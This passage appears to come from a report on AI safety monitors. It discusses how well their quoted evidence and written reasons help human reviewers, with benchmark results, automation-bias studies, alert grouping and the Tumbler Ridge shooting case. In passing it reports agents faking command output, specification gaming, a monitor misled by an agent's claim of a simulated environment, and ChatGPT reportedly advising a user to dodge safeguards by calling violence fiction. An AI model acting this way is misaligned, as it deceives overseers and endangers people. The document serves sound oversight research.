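| Category | Safety issue | Reading credentials |
| Severity | Severe | Minor if the password is only for tests, severe if it is live |
| Quotations | "credentials.env" | Step 14, command: "cat credentials.env". Step 14, output: "# tests only". Project instructions: "Load credentials.env before running tests." |
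| Rule | None | "Agents may read credentials only when the task requires it." |
| Reason | The agent was collecting passwords to send to an outside server. | A test could not reach the database, so the agent opened the file that holds the database password. The engineer's request does not mention the file. No later command contains the password. |
| Still unknown | Nothing | Whether the label "tests only" is accurate |

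The bad report looks complete, but a reviewer can check only one fact in it, the file's name. With the good report, the reviewer can ask the engineer one question and close the case. The good report's statement that the agent never used the password again still needs care, because no quotation can show this. Software can search the later commands for the password, though it would miss an encoded copy.

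### Asking for evidence changes the verdict

It might seem that asking a monitor for quotations could only make it more careful. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, found that it often makes monitors flag more innocent behaviour. Their benchmark has 3,010 samples, half of them misbehaviour and half benign responses to the same tasks. It covers three kinds of misbehaviour:

- Safety and permission violations include insecure code and help with harmful requests.
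- In sycophancy and bias, a model gives in to a misleading cue, such as a user who is certain that the answer is D.
- In specification gaming, a model exploits a loophole in how its work will be scored, for instance by hard-coding the expected results.

To be sure the cue caused the error, the researchers kept a sycophancy case only if the same model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it.

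Twenty-two language models served as monitors, each with two prompts. One prompt required only a true-or-false answer. The other also required categories, severities and exact quotations, and included an instruction to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient.

Across the models, the request for evidence reduced misses on safety and permission violations but sharply increased false alarms. It helped little with sycophancy, where monitors missed many cases and raised few false alarms with either prompt. The paper gives exact figures for four of the models. In each cell below, the first number is for the bare verdict and the second for the verdict with evidence:

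| Monitor | Safety violations missed | False alarms on safety | Sycophancy missed | False alarms on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49%, 46% | 29%, 37% | 29%, 11% | 25%, 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1%, 0% | 47%, 69% | 33%, 37% | 21%, 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6%, 1% | 40%, 66% | 24%, 17% | 18%, 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14%, 4% | 52%, 47% | 49%, 41% | 14%, 11% |

When asked for evidence, DeepSeek-V3 caught one more of every 100 violations but wrongly flagged 22 more of every 100 benign responses. Suppose it were the second stage in the earlier example, checking 10,000 false flags a day. If the benchmark's rates held, asking for evidence would increase the false flags it passed on from 4,700 to 6,900, adding about 183 hours of review a day.

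The pattern has exceptions. Qwen3-14B made fewer errors of both kinds when it had to give evidence. GPT-4o-mini caught much more sycophancy, but its false alarms more than doubled.

Yang and colleagues think monitors read too much into text that is easy to quote. A harmless answer about a dangerous subject contains plenty of alarming phrases, and a monitor that has to quote something will find one. Sycophancy rarely produces such phrases, because the user's cue can distort the reasoning at many points without making any single line look wrong.

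This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and their two prompts also differ in other ways. In the evidence prompt, they instruct the monitor to look for misbehaviour and also for "misbehavior-driven features that could degrade safety or reliability". This target is much broader, so the wording alone could have produced more flags.

For sycophancy, a comparison would be better evidence than a quotation. To show that a cue changed an answer, someone has to ask the question again without the cue, as the researchers did when they built the benchmark. A monitoring system could do the same and report that the model chose D with the user's remark and C without it.

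### Deciding first and quoting afterwards

One remedy is to have the monitor decide before it looks for quotations. Putting the verdict first in the output is not enough, because the evidence prompt in AutoMonitor-Bench already did that. The monitor had still read the instruction to find evidence before it gave its verdict. A safer design makes two separate requests:

1. The monitor reads the transcript and returns only a verdict.
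2. If the verdict is "misbehaviour", a new request asks for the passages that support it, any passages that count against it, and the rule.

The system then asks for evidence only after the monitor has raised a flag, so the request can't add false alarms. Yang and colleagues did not test this design, which also gives up the reduction in misses. If the second request produces no good quotation, the system should still send the flag, with a note that no good quotation was found. Dropping such flags would discard many correct flags for sycophancy.

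A second request need not add much compute, since few transcripts reach it. *RealGuard* (2026) includes in its comparison guard models that classify before they explain, and it counts their explanation time separately.

Research on language models that judge other models' answers gives mixed support for giving a verdict before a critique. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had such judges check medical and scientific answers against written criteria. Judges that gave the verdict first were the most accurate in five of eight settings, and their critiques matched their verdicts better in seven of eight. The researchers suspect that a weak judge's faulty critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. But deciding first also made judges more likely to say that an answer met a criterion, so they wrongly passed more answers that didn't.

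*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when they had to decide without writing an explanation first. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested judges that compare two answers and don't naturally begin with a verdict. When these judges had to give a verdict immediately, swapping the order of the answers reversed it 90% of the time, compared with 48% when they could finish writing. A monitor that needs to reason should therefore do so before giving its verdict, and leave only the search for quotations until afterwards.

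Some evidence also supports gathering quotations before reaching a verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small judges on pairs of summaries with the same content but misleading labels about which kind of system wrote each one. After learning the true labels, ordinary judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the texts were the same. Judges that first had to quote evidence on both summaries, and could not edit it afterwards, changed 5% to 22%.

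These judges collected evidence on both sides under fixed headings, while the prompt in AutoMonitor-Bench asked only for signs of misbehaviour. That may explain why asking for evidence helped these judges but often increased false alarms in AutoMonitor-Bench. A monitor that also had to quote evidence of innocent behaviour might do well, but this is a guess. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and reported no confidence intervals.

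### Checking that a quotation exists

A monitor's written reason can fail in three ways. It may quote text that isn't in the source, the quotation may not support the claim, or the reason may not reflect why the monitor reached its verdict.

Software can check whether a quotation appears in the transcript by searching for its exact words, ignoring differences in spacing. It should also record who wrote the passage, because "send me the password" means something different in the engineer's request than in a web page that the agent read. It should show the surrounding lines too, since a monitor could quote "copy the password" from "do not copy the password".

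This check takes almost no effort, so a team should run it on every flag and remove any quotation that fails. The team can't rely on reviewers to notice bad quotations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people why they had believed an AI's explanation. A common answer was that it included quotations, even when the quotations were wrong.

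A genuine quotation can still come from a false record, as in the sessions where OpenAI's agents faked the output of their own commands.

### Checking that it supports the claim

A second language model can judge whether a passage supports a claim, but not reliably. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared several models with a legal expert on whether extracted passages supported court decisions. Agreement was at best fair, scoring 0.2 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison used only 30 documents, so these figures are uncertain. The expert's judgments were stable, while the models often disagreed about the same document.

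The wording of the question matters a great deal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied explanations that language models wrote for refused requests. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualified it. The model's explanation was true but mentioned only the assets, so if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again.

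Among explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, 37% would still have left the person who acted on them with a refusal. Language models approved nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong model spotted the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

A monitor's report can be incomplete in the same way. Suppose an agent opens a password file without permission and later sends customer data to an outside server, but the report cites only the file. If the engineer says that opening the file was fine, the reviewer may dismiss the flag. An automated check should include a question such as "If the agent had permission to open this file, would anything else in the session break a rule?" The monitor's own prompt should include an instruction to list every rule that applies. In Arunkumar V's tests, a similar instruction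 helped every open model that had room to improve.

### Checking that the reason is faithful

Testing whether a reason is faithful requires changing something in the transcript and running the monitor again, as with a probe, because nobody can tell from reading the reason alone. If renaming credentials.env to settings.env makes the flag disappear, the monitor was reacting to the file's name, whatever reason appears in its report. Software can do this for any flag with one extra run. It is harder to know what to change, since the real cause may be something that the report doesn't mention and the team hasn't thought of.

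Blunt wording is one such cause. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that every monitor it tested tended to treat explicit language as harm. Changing only the internal signal for explicitness could also shift one guard model's verdict. That model's report would presumably cite the harm in a request and not the blunt wording, even if the wording decided the verdict.

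A monitor may also reach its verdict before it writes any reasoning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found this in a guard model trained to reason first and label afterwards. The written reasoning only restated the verdict, and the same base model was just as accurate when trained to give a verdict directly. Such reasoning can still describe the case correctly, but it may mislead an engineer who uses it to find a fault in the monitor.

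The guard model that writes its reasoning on demand has a similar problem. Its reconstructed reasoning scored 0.83 to 0.89 for similarity in meaning to the reasoning of the model that trained it. These scores show that the guard has learned to write like that model, but similarity alone can't show what led to the guard's verdict.

A team can measure how often a monitor's reasons are faithful by planting something that could influence its verdict and checking whether the reasons mention it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a hint into a model's reasoning that led it to leave out an answer it would normally give. The researchers then asked the model why it had omitted the answer, and another model classified each explanation as disclosure, fabrication or evasion. A monitoring team could label harmless transcripts "high-risk user" and count how often the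 label changes the verdict without appearing in the reason.

Automatically sorting the explanations can introduce errors. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a small model matched human judgments 80% of the time on whether a written reason acknowledged a hint's influence. But when it labeled a reason as acknowledging that influence, it was right only 36% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. Searching for the hint's words is even less reliable, because a model can repeat a hint in order to reject it.

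The faithfulness of the written reasons matters most to the engineers who maintain the monitor. A reviewer deciding about one session depends more on whether the quotations appear in that session and support the monitor's claims.

### Persuasive when right and when wrong

Automation bias arises partly because checking takes effort. People may accept a clear paragraph with a verdict only because it saves them that effort.

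Si and colleagues measured the effect with 80 online workers, who each judged whether 20 difficult claims were true. Some saw only the claim, and others also saw passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT, or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. In its ordinary explanations, ChatGPT judged the claim correctly 78% of the time.

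| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they weren't distinguishing between the two. Adding the passages did not reliably fix this.

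The explanations and the passages produced almost the same accuracy, 74% and 73%, but the explanations took one minute per claim to use instead of two and a half. Based on the figures in the table, explanations lead to higher accuracy than the passages only if they are right more than about 70% of the time.

Most monitors' flags are right far less often than that. In the earlier example, 15% of the flags left after the second stage are right. If reviewers responded as these workers did, they would judge about 43% of those flags correctly when each came with a persuasive argument for guilt, and about 58% when each came with source passages alone. Real reviewers would soon learn to doubt a monitor that is usually wrong, so the true gap is probably smaller. The explanations also came from a 2023 model. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

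### A study of explanation styles for security analysts

The study by Rajhans described earlier is the closest to security work, but it provides little evidence about written reasons. Participants were right 71% of the time with a written reason of two or three sentences and 65% of the time with the confidence display. They were also fastest with written reasons, at 16.7 seconds per alert. Every display included some explanation, so the study can't show whether a reason is better than none.

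The difference between 71% and 65% is about six judgments out of 96, and Rajhans does not report it as significant. Rajhans also doesn't say whether the alerts rotated between displays, so one display may have had easier alerts. The reported test statistic of 18.4 is surprisingly high. Each person judged only four alerts per display, so individual scores are very noisy, and with ordinary random errors, accuracy differences of this size should give a statistic of about 3. The reported value would make sense only if nearly everyone got the same alerts wrong.

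The paper reports that novices tended to accept written reasons uncritically. Oddly, it still recommends written reasons as the main display for junior analysts.

### Showing evidence before the verdict

If seeing a verdict makes people stop checking, a team can show them only the evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Online raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out exact quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters, averaging 72 people, saw different parts of its output. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure and was right only 60.5% of the time. This is a fairly good model of a monitor that passes doubtful cases to people.

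Showing only search results and quotations worked best. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw these were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Every version of the assistant carried warnings that its information could mislead, so warnings alone do not prevent automation bias.

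The benefit of quotations faded as the raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided raters were correct 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer improved raters' accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and the full display with the verdict and its confidence reduced it. Reviewers at an AI company do this work every day, so they may be more like the experienced raters. Quotations could still save them time in long agent sessions.

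The review software can withhold the severity and the written reason until the reviewer has read the quotations and recorded a provisional decision. Reviewers will still know that the monitor flagged whatever they see. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to make their own decision first, but they did not test this themselves. The extra step takes time, and it may make reviewers slow to change their minds when the monitor's reason is right.

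### Giving the strongest innocent reading

Another remedy is for the monitor to give the case for an innocent explanation alongside its reasons for suspicion. For the credentials file, the innocent explanation might read, "The project's instructions tell developers to load this file before running tests, and the agent opened it after a test failed."

In the ChatGPT experiment, arguments for both sides raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims that the one-sided explanation got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims that the explanation got right. Jain and colleagues tried a similar display, with two full arguments for opposite verdicts. The display didn't help when the assistant was right or hurt when the assistant was wrong, and they suggest that raters may have ignored it.

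Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, report a more favourable result. They gave school leavers an AI's answers, half of them wrong, to hard science and mathematics exam questions. People accepted 54% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58% when they also saw an argument for it, and 47% when they saw arguments for and against.

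These differences are small for a study with 25 people per group. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so the gap between 54% and 47% could easily be due to chance. The table in Palod and colleagues' paper shows that both the two-sided display and a summary of the AI's reasoning helped people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though the summary helped less. Their text says that only the two-sided display did so. As in the fraud trials, people's preferences were a poor guide to which display helped them judge correctly. They rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, although it led them to accept the most wrong answers.

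An innocent explanation needs the same checks as an accusation, because language models can write innocent explanations for almost any case. When Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to defend a false claim about a baseball manager's record, it changed his ranking from fifth to third to support the claim. An innocent explanation of an agent's behavior should also rest on evidence the agent did not write. Anthropic's monitor missed most of a real attack because it relied on the agent's statements that the environment was simulated.

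Most flags are false, and arguments for both sides help most with those, but they may also lead reviewers to dismiss some true flags. For severe flags, where a miss does the most harm, showing the evidence without arguments looks like the better choice. When ChatGPT was right, people who saw only the passages were accurate 79% of the time, compared with 73% for people who saw two-sided arguments. The two groups did about equally well when it was wrong. People who saw only the passages took two and a half minutes per claim, which is manageable for a team's few severe flags.

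## Context and escalation rules, with the Tumbler Ridge case

A reviewer can read an accurate quotation of what a user wrote and still not know what to do about it. Someone who describes a school shooting to a chatbot may be writing a novel, trying to understand the news or planning an attack, and the flagged passage could read the same in all three cases. The reviewer also needs facts from outside the passage and a rule for how to act on them.

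### What the flagged passage leaves out

The rest of the conversation is the easiest context to add. If a violent passage follows forty pages of earlier chapters, it is much more likely to be part of a novel. Earlier flags on the same account also help, because a single violent passage is weaker evidence than a month of them. Permission can matter too, since a company may let a verified security firm ask questions that would get another customer banned.

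Flags on agents need the same additions. Suppose the agent that opened credentials.env had opened three other password files that week, each time with a plausible excuse. The fourth case would deserve more than a quick question to the engineer.

OpenAI tells its reviewers to consider the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. Its stated reason is that automated systems can pick up signs of trouble without fully capturing intent. The reviewers then choose between several outcomes, each with its own test. The last column below gives examples of evidence that would help:

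| Decision | Test in OpenAI's process | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss or give low priority | The activity breaks no rule or poses little risk | Earlier chapters of the same story |
| Ban | The user broke the usage policies | The quoted passage and the policy |
| Investigate further | There are signs of potentially serious real-world harm | Earlier flags and other accounts |
| Notify police | There is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Signs of intent, a target, a weapon or a date |

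A ban depends mostly on what the user has already written, so quoting the user and citing a rule may be enough to justify it. Notifying the police requires predicting what the user will do offline, and a conversation is often poor evidence for that.

### How security tools group related alerts

Security teams have long had to judge alerts that mean little alone. In *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres*, Eckhoff, Flydal and colleagues (2025) give the example of repeated wrong passwords on an account, which matter much more if the same user then logs in from a suspicious location. An experienced analyst finds such links by pivoting: searching for other recent alerts that involve the same machine, user or internet address, then repeating the search with any new ones that turn up.

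Eckhoff and colleagues do this searching in advance:

1. Software extracts the internet addresses, machine names and usernames from each alert.
2. For each of these values, it puts the alerts that share it in order of time and links each one to the next.
3. It removes any link that spans more than a set time.
4. The alerts that are still connected form a group, which the analyst reviews as one case.

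They also trained a neural network to match new groups with past incidents, so that an analyst can start from what the team learned last time.

A company could group flags on its agents in the same way. One session might read a database password for a good reason, and another might use it to connect to the customer database an hour later. Neither would look alarming alone, but grouping them by password would send both to the same reviewer.

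Eckhoff and colleagues suggest not using values such as a proxy server's address as links, because they can connect unrelated machines. For a chatbot, a school's shared internet address could link one pupil's violent messages to every other pupil. A short time limit avoids some false links but also misses true ones, such as when a person comes back months after a ban.

### Adding up the risk

Risk-based alerting is a related method that security teams have used since about 2018. Each alert adds points to the risk score of the user or machine it concerns, and an analyst gets a case only when the score is high enough or a suspicious combination appears. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic may each be harmless, but if all three occur on one machine within a day, someone may have infected it and begun stealing data.

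Some teams have reported large gains from this, including an 80% cut in alerts, but these were anecdotes from individual companies. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ran the first systematic test. They turned the method into a way of ranking alerts, using five signs of risk:

| Sign of higher risk | Reasoning | Possible equivalent in AI monitoring |
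|---|---|---|
| A severe rule fired | The rule's author expected serious harm | A flag for planning violence |
| Many alerts close together | Attacks often cause a burst of alerts | Twenty flags in one evening |
| Several kinds of alert | A harmless fault tends to set off one rule repeatedly | Flags for both violence and weapons |
| A rare kind of alert | Attacks differ from normal activity | A first flag after years of use |
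| No regular timing | Harmless automated tasks run on a schedule | An agent's flag outside its nightly job |

Across eight datasets, ranking alerts by severity alone gave an average AUROC of 0.72. The best single sign averaged 0.87, and a weighted combination of all five averaged 0.92. This large improvement took very little computation. However, the datasets came from one company network and four test networks, and even the company data contained a simulated attack. Uetz and colleagues also measured only the ranking and assumed that every alert takes equally long to review.

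An invented example shows why it helps to combine different signs. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone dangerous, and each of three kinds of flag is ten times as common on dangerous accounts as on harmless ones. One flag raises the chance of danger to about 1 in 10,000. All three together raise it to about 1 in 100, provided the flags are independent. A crime writer's fortieth violence flag is not independent of the first thirty-nine, so it should barely raise the estimated chance of danger.

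Uetz and colleagues scored alerts rather than users or machines, because an analyst who sees a user's high total still has to find out what caused it. A reviewer told only that an account has a risk score of 87 would have the same problem, so the case should list the flags behind the total, with their dates and outcomes.

### Choosing which context to show

Showing every available fact would overwhelm the reviewer, so *ContextBuddy* tries to learn which facts are worth showing. For each new alert, it suggests groups of features, such as packet counts or traffic contents, based on which groups analysts asked for in past investigations. Its interface shows SHAP evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending a verdict.

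The rise in accuracy from 65.4% to 86.5% mentioned earlier was measured in 13 people, none of them security analysts, who also took 24% less time. The version that made all its suggestions at once worked best, while a version that exchanged suggestions with the user over several rounds gave mixed results. The gains were much smaller with simulated analysts. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on the other.

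These results are encouraging, but we can learn little from them about the context that AI reviewers most often lack. The tool learned from simulated analysts because the researchers had too few records of real ones. A tool that copies analysts will presumably also overlook what they overlook. The tool in this study also chose only among columns of the same traffic record, with the internet addresses removed, so it could not have told an analyst in Illinois that a colleague owned the suspicious scanner.

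### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the small town of Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees then debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

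OpenAI banned the account. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later described the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. Human reviewers had considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. From what they could see, they found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral.

Two months after the ban, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described the rule to the public. A small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others, and might refer a case to the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The company did not refer cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy.

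On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 people were injured. The Wall Street Journal reports that local police had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it.

OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once the suspect's name was public, the company found that she had opened a second account after the ban, and that its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed it. Reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed the ban about ten days after the shooting.

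O'Leary's letter followed on 26 February, two days after OpenAI met Canadian ministers. She wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing a target, a weapon or a date, and that mental-health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. She said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on the automated systems' thresholds.

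In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert the police (Fortune, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026).

### Lawsuits, inquiries and a proposed law

Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, and school staff and students filed 30 more in September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province then sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

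By mid-November there were 41 lawsuits. McIntyre (2026) sets out the main arguments in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. In California, psychotherapists have a duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, arguing that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The court has not yet decided whether the lawsuits can go ahead.

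On 3 December 2026, the judge ordered the release of the chat logs. OpenAI had wanted them sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and a US law on stored communications. The judge found these reasons insufficient, and noted that the province opposed sealing and that nobody there had claimed a privacy interest. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that most of the logs are due to be released on 8 December, without the parts about making weapons and explosives. The logs may show how much evidence the reviewers had in June 2025, which is still unclear.

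In June, British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened a separate investigation into how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its answers could influence behaviour. In September, the commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI has challenged the order in court, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

The Canadian government introduced a bill in June that would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) quotes a safety advocate who thinks the bill's effect will depend on the details. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

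### What a better justification could have changed

In June 2025, the monitor flagged the account and reviewers took the flag seriously. They banned the account, so they agreed that the messages broke the rules. A list of suspicious words or a clearer explanation of why the classifier fired would only have confirmed this. They disagreed about whether the messages showed a credible and imminent risk.

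If O'Leary is right that OpenAI would now refer the same account, the referral rule mattered more than the information reviewers saw. Her statement is only moderate evidence, because the company made it knowing about the attack and under pressure from ministers. A fairer test would mix the account with several hundred other banned ones, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and ask reviewers who don't know the case to apply the new criteria. If they referred this account and half of the others, the new rule would have caught it only because reviewers were reporting a great many people.

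The headline rule has hardly changed. In 2025 OpenAI looked for an imminent threat of serious physical harm, and in April 2026 it still looked for an imminent and credible risk of harm. The main difference is in how reviewers should treat missing details. A user who never names a date may have no plan, or may simply not have told the chatbot. A useful justification would keep those possibilities apart. For an invented user, it might read:

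- **Intent:** The user wrote twice that the scenes were "not just a story". Both messages are quoted.
- **Target:** The user described a school but did not name one.
- **Weapon:** The user mentioned owning a rifle. Nobody has confirmed this.
- **Date:** The user gave none.
- **History:** The account had three earlier flags for violence in two weeks. Reviewers upheld two.
- **Innocent reading:** The user asked for help with dialogue in one conversation, but not in the flagged ones.

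This layout would make a disagreement explicit, though it would not decide the case. Two people could agree on every line and still differ on whether a missing date rules out a referral. They could then take that question to whoever is responsible for the rule.

The line about an innocent reading needs particular caution. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional, according to The Canadian Press. A user's claim that something is fiction therefore needs checking, much like an agent's claim that its surroundings are simulated. Finished chapters are better evidence, though a determined person could produce those too.

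OpenAI did not have some of the most important context. It knew about the messages, while the police knew about the visits and the guns. These facts look much worse together, and a referral was the only obvious way to combine them. This is a good argument for a lower referral threshold when police can check what they already know about a person before deciding whether to visit. It is far from certain that a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had already intervened in the home, and eight months passed between the ban and the shooting.

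The second account is a clearer failure of context. Banning an account also ends the company's view of what the user does next. If OpenAI had linked the two accounts, reviewers of any flag on the second would also have seen the first account and the employees' earlier concerns about it. Even without a new flag, the return of someone banned for violent messages could have prompted a second look. Alert grouping would need long time limits to connect such accounts, at least for the few users whom reviewers had seriously considered reporting.

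Old cases also need a second review when the rule changes. O'Leary wrote that experts had begun helping with the criteria "several months ago", which was before the attack. She did not say when the new criteria took effect or mention any review of accounts banned under the old ones. Rechecking every past ban would be a huge task, but the cases staff had disagreed about might take a few days.

The OpenAI leaders who made the decision may not have read the messages as closely as the reviewers had. Public accounts do not show what the leaders saw before they decided. When reviewers recommend a referral, they should pass the case up with their recommendation and the original quotations, because a summary that omits the disturbing details could make a serious case look routine. Anyone who overrules the reviewers should record why.

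### The risk of reporting too many people

After an attack, it is easy to see which account the company should have reported, but beforehand that account is one of many. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause people and their families.

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom ten will carry out an attack this year after discussing violence with it. Suppose also that the company refers nine of those ten to the police, but wrongly refers one in 100,000 of its other users. It would then report about 5,000 innocent people, or more than 550 for every correct referral.

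By the rule given earlier for escalating a flag, these referrals are still justified if a missed attack is at least 556 times as bad as a needless referral, and many people would say it is. But that calculation assumes that every correct referral prevents an attack. If the police can prevent only one in five, an attack would have to be about 2,800 times as bad. Whether a referral is justified also depends on what it leads to. A quiet check of police records does very little harm to an innocent person, but sending armed officers to the home of someone in a mental-health crisis could cause the kind of harm the referral was meant to prevent.

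More reports also shift triage to the police, who see less of the conversation than the company does and may learn to ignore its referrals. Some people would also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people it might have persuaded to get help.

If courts penalise only missed cases, the lawsuits could push companies towards over-reporting, as fear of blame did with the hired security analysts. That risk is a reason to count needless referrals and publish the total alongside the number of warranted ones, though it is not a reason to excuse the company in this case.

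### Reading more of a user's conversations

Most of the context that would help a reviewer is in private conversations, and most flagged users have done nothing wrong. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations a day, opening a month of history for every flag would mean reading the private messages of up to 10,000 innocent people a day. If the second monitor removed most of the false flags first, that number would fall to about 500, which would protect privacy as well as save time.

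OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information, keeps the work inside secure systems and reserves in-depth investigation for a small share of cases. It has not said how many messages a reviewer can open at each stage. A company could widen access step by step:

1. The reviewer first sees the flagged passage and a few messages on either side, which should be enough to dismiss most benign triggers.
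2. If those don't settle the case, the reviewer opens the whole conversation.
3. For signs of serious harm, the reviewer sees earlier flags and their outcomes, then other conversations if a second person approves.
4. Only someone preparing a referral learns the user's name and location.

However, the first step can hide the pattern that would justify the second. OpenAI notes that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several. Software can partly solve this by searching the account's history and returning only the passages relevant to the flag. A person then reads less, but the company still has to store and scan the history. The software may also pick only the incriminating passages, so reviewers of a serious case also need a random sample of the rest, as in Anthropic's summaries of computer use.

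Companies can also limit what they share. When OpenAI's reviewers find signs of acute distress on a teenager's account, the company may notify a linked parent, sharing only the information needed to keep the child safe. A referral to the police could include the threatening messages and the reasons for concern, and leave out unrelated conversations about health or family.

A law that required such searches would also raise questions about rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the proposed law, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill may affect. A company that reads conversations because the state has ordered it to is in a different position from one that is enforcing its own rules, because the more closely a law specifies what companies must look for and report, the harder it becomes to treat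 their reviewers as purely private actors.

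## Correcting false positives and testing whether justifications help

A reviewer's verdict closes one case, and it can also change which flags the team gets next month. For that, the team needs to know why the reviewer decided as they did, because "dismissed" can mean several things. A reason code is a short label that the reviewer picks from a fixed list when closing a flag. For an agent that opens a credentials file, the list might look like this:

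| Reason code | Example | What the team can change |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't happen | The agent only listed the file's name | Retrain the monitor or correct its prompt |
| The agent had permission | The project's instructions say to load the file | Give the monitor those instructions, or suppress such flags for that project |
| Too minor to act on | The file holds a dummy password | Raise the severity a flag needs before a person sees it |
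| Real breach | The agent sent a live password to an outside server | Keep the case for training and testing |
| Not enough evidence | Nobody could find out whether the password was live | Add the missing fact to future justifications |

Flags closed for lack of evidence should not be counted as false positives. A monitor trained to treat them as harmless would learn to ignore unresolved cases. It also helps to record whether the monitor's written reason was right, separately from whether the flag was correct.

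*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording which version of the monitor produced each verdict. Otherwise, a team that rewrites the monitor's prompt in March may set its threshold in April using verdicts on flags the new version would never raise.

### Why verdicts make poor training data

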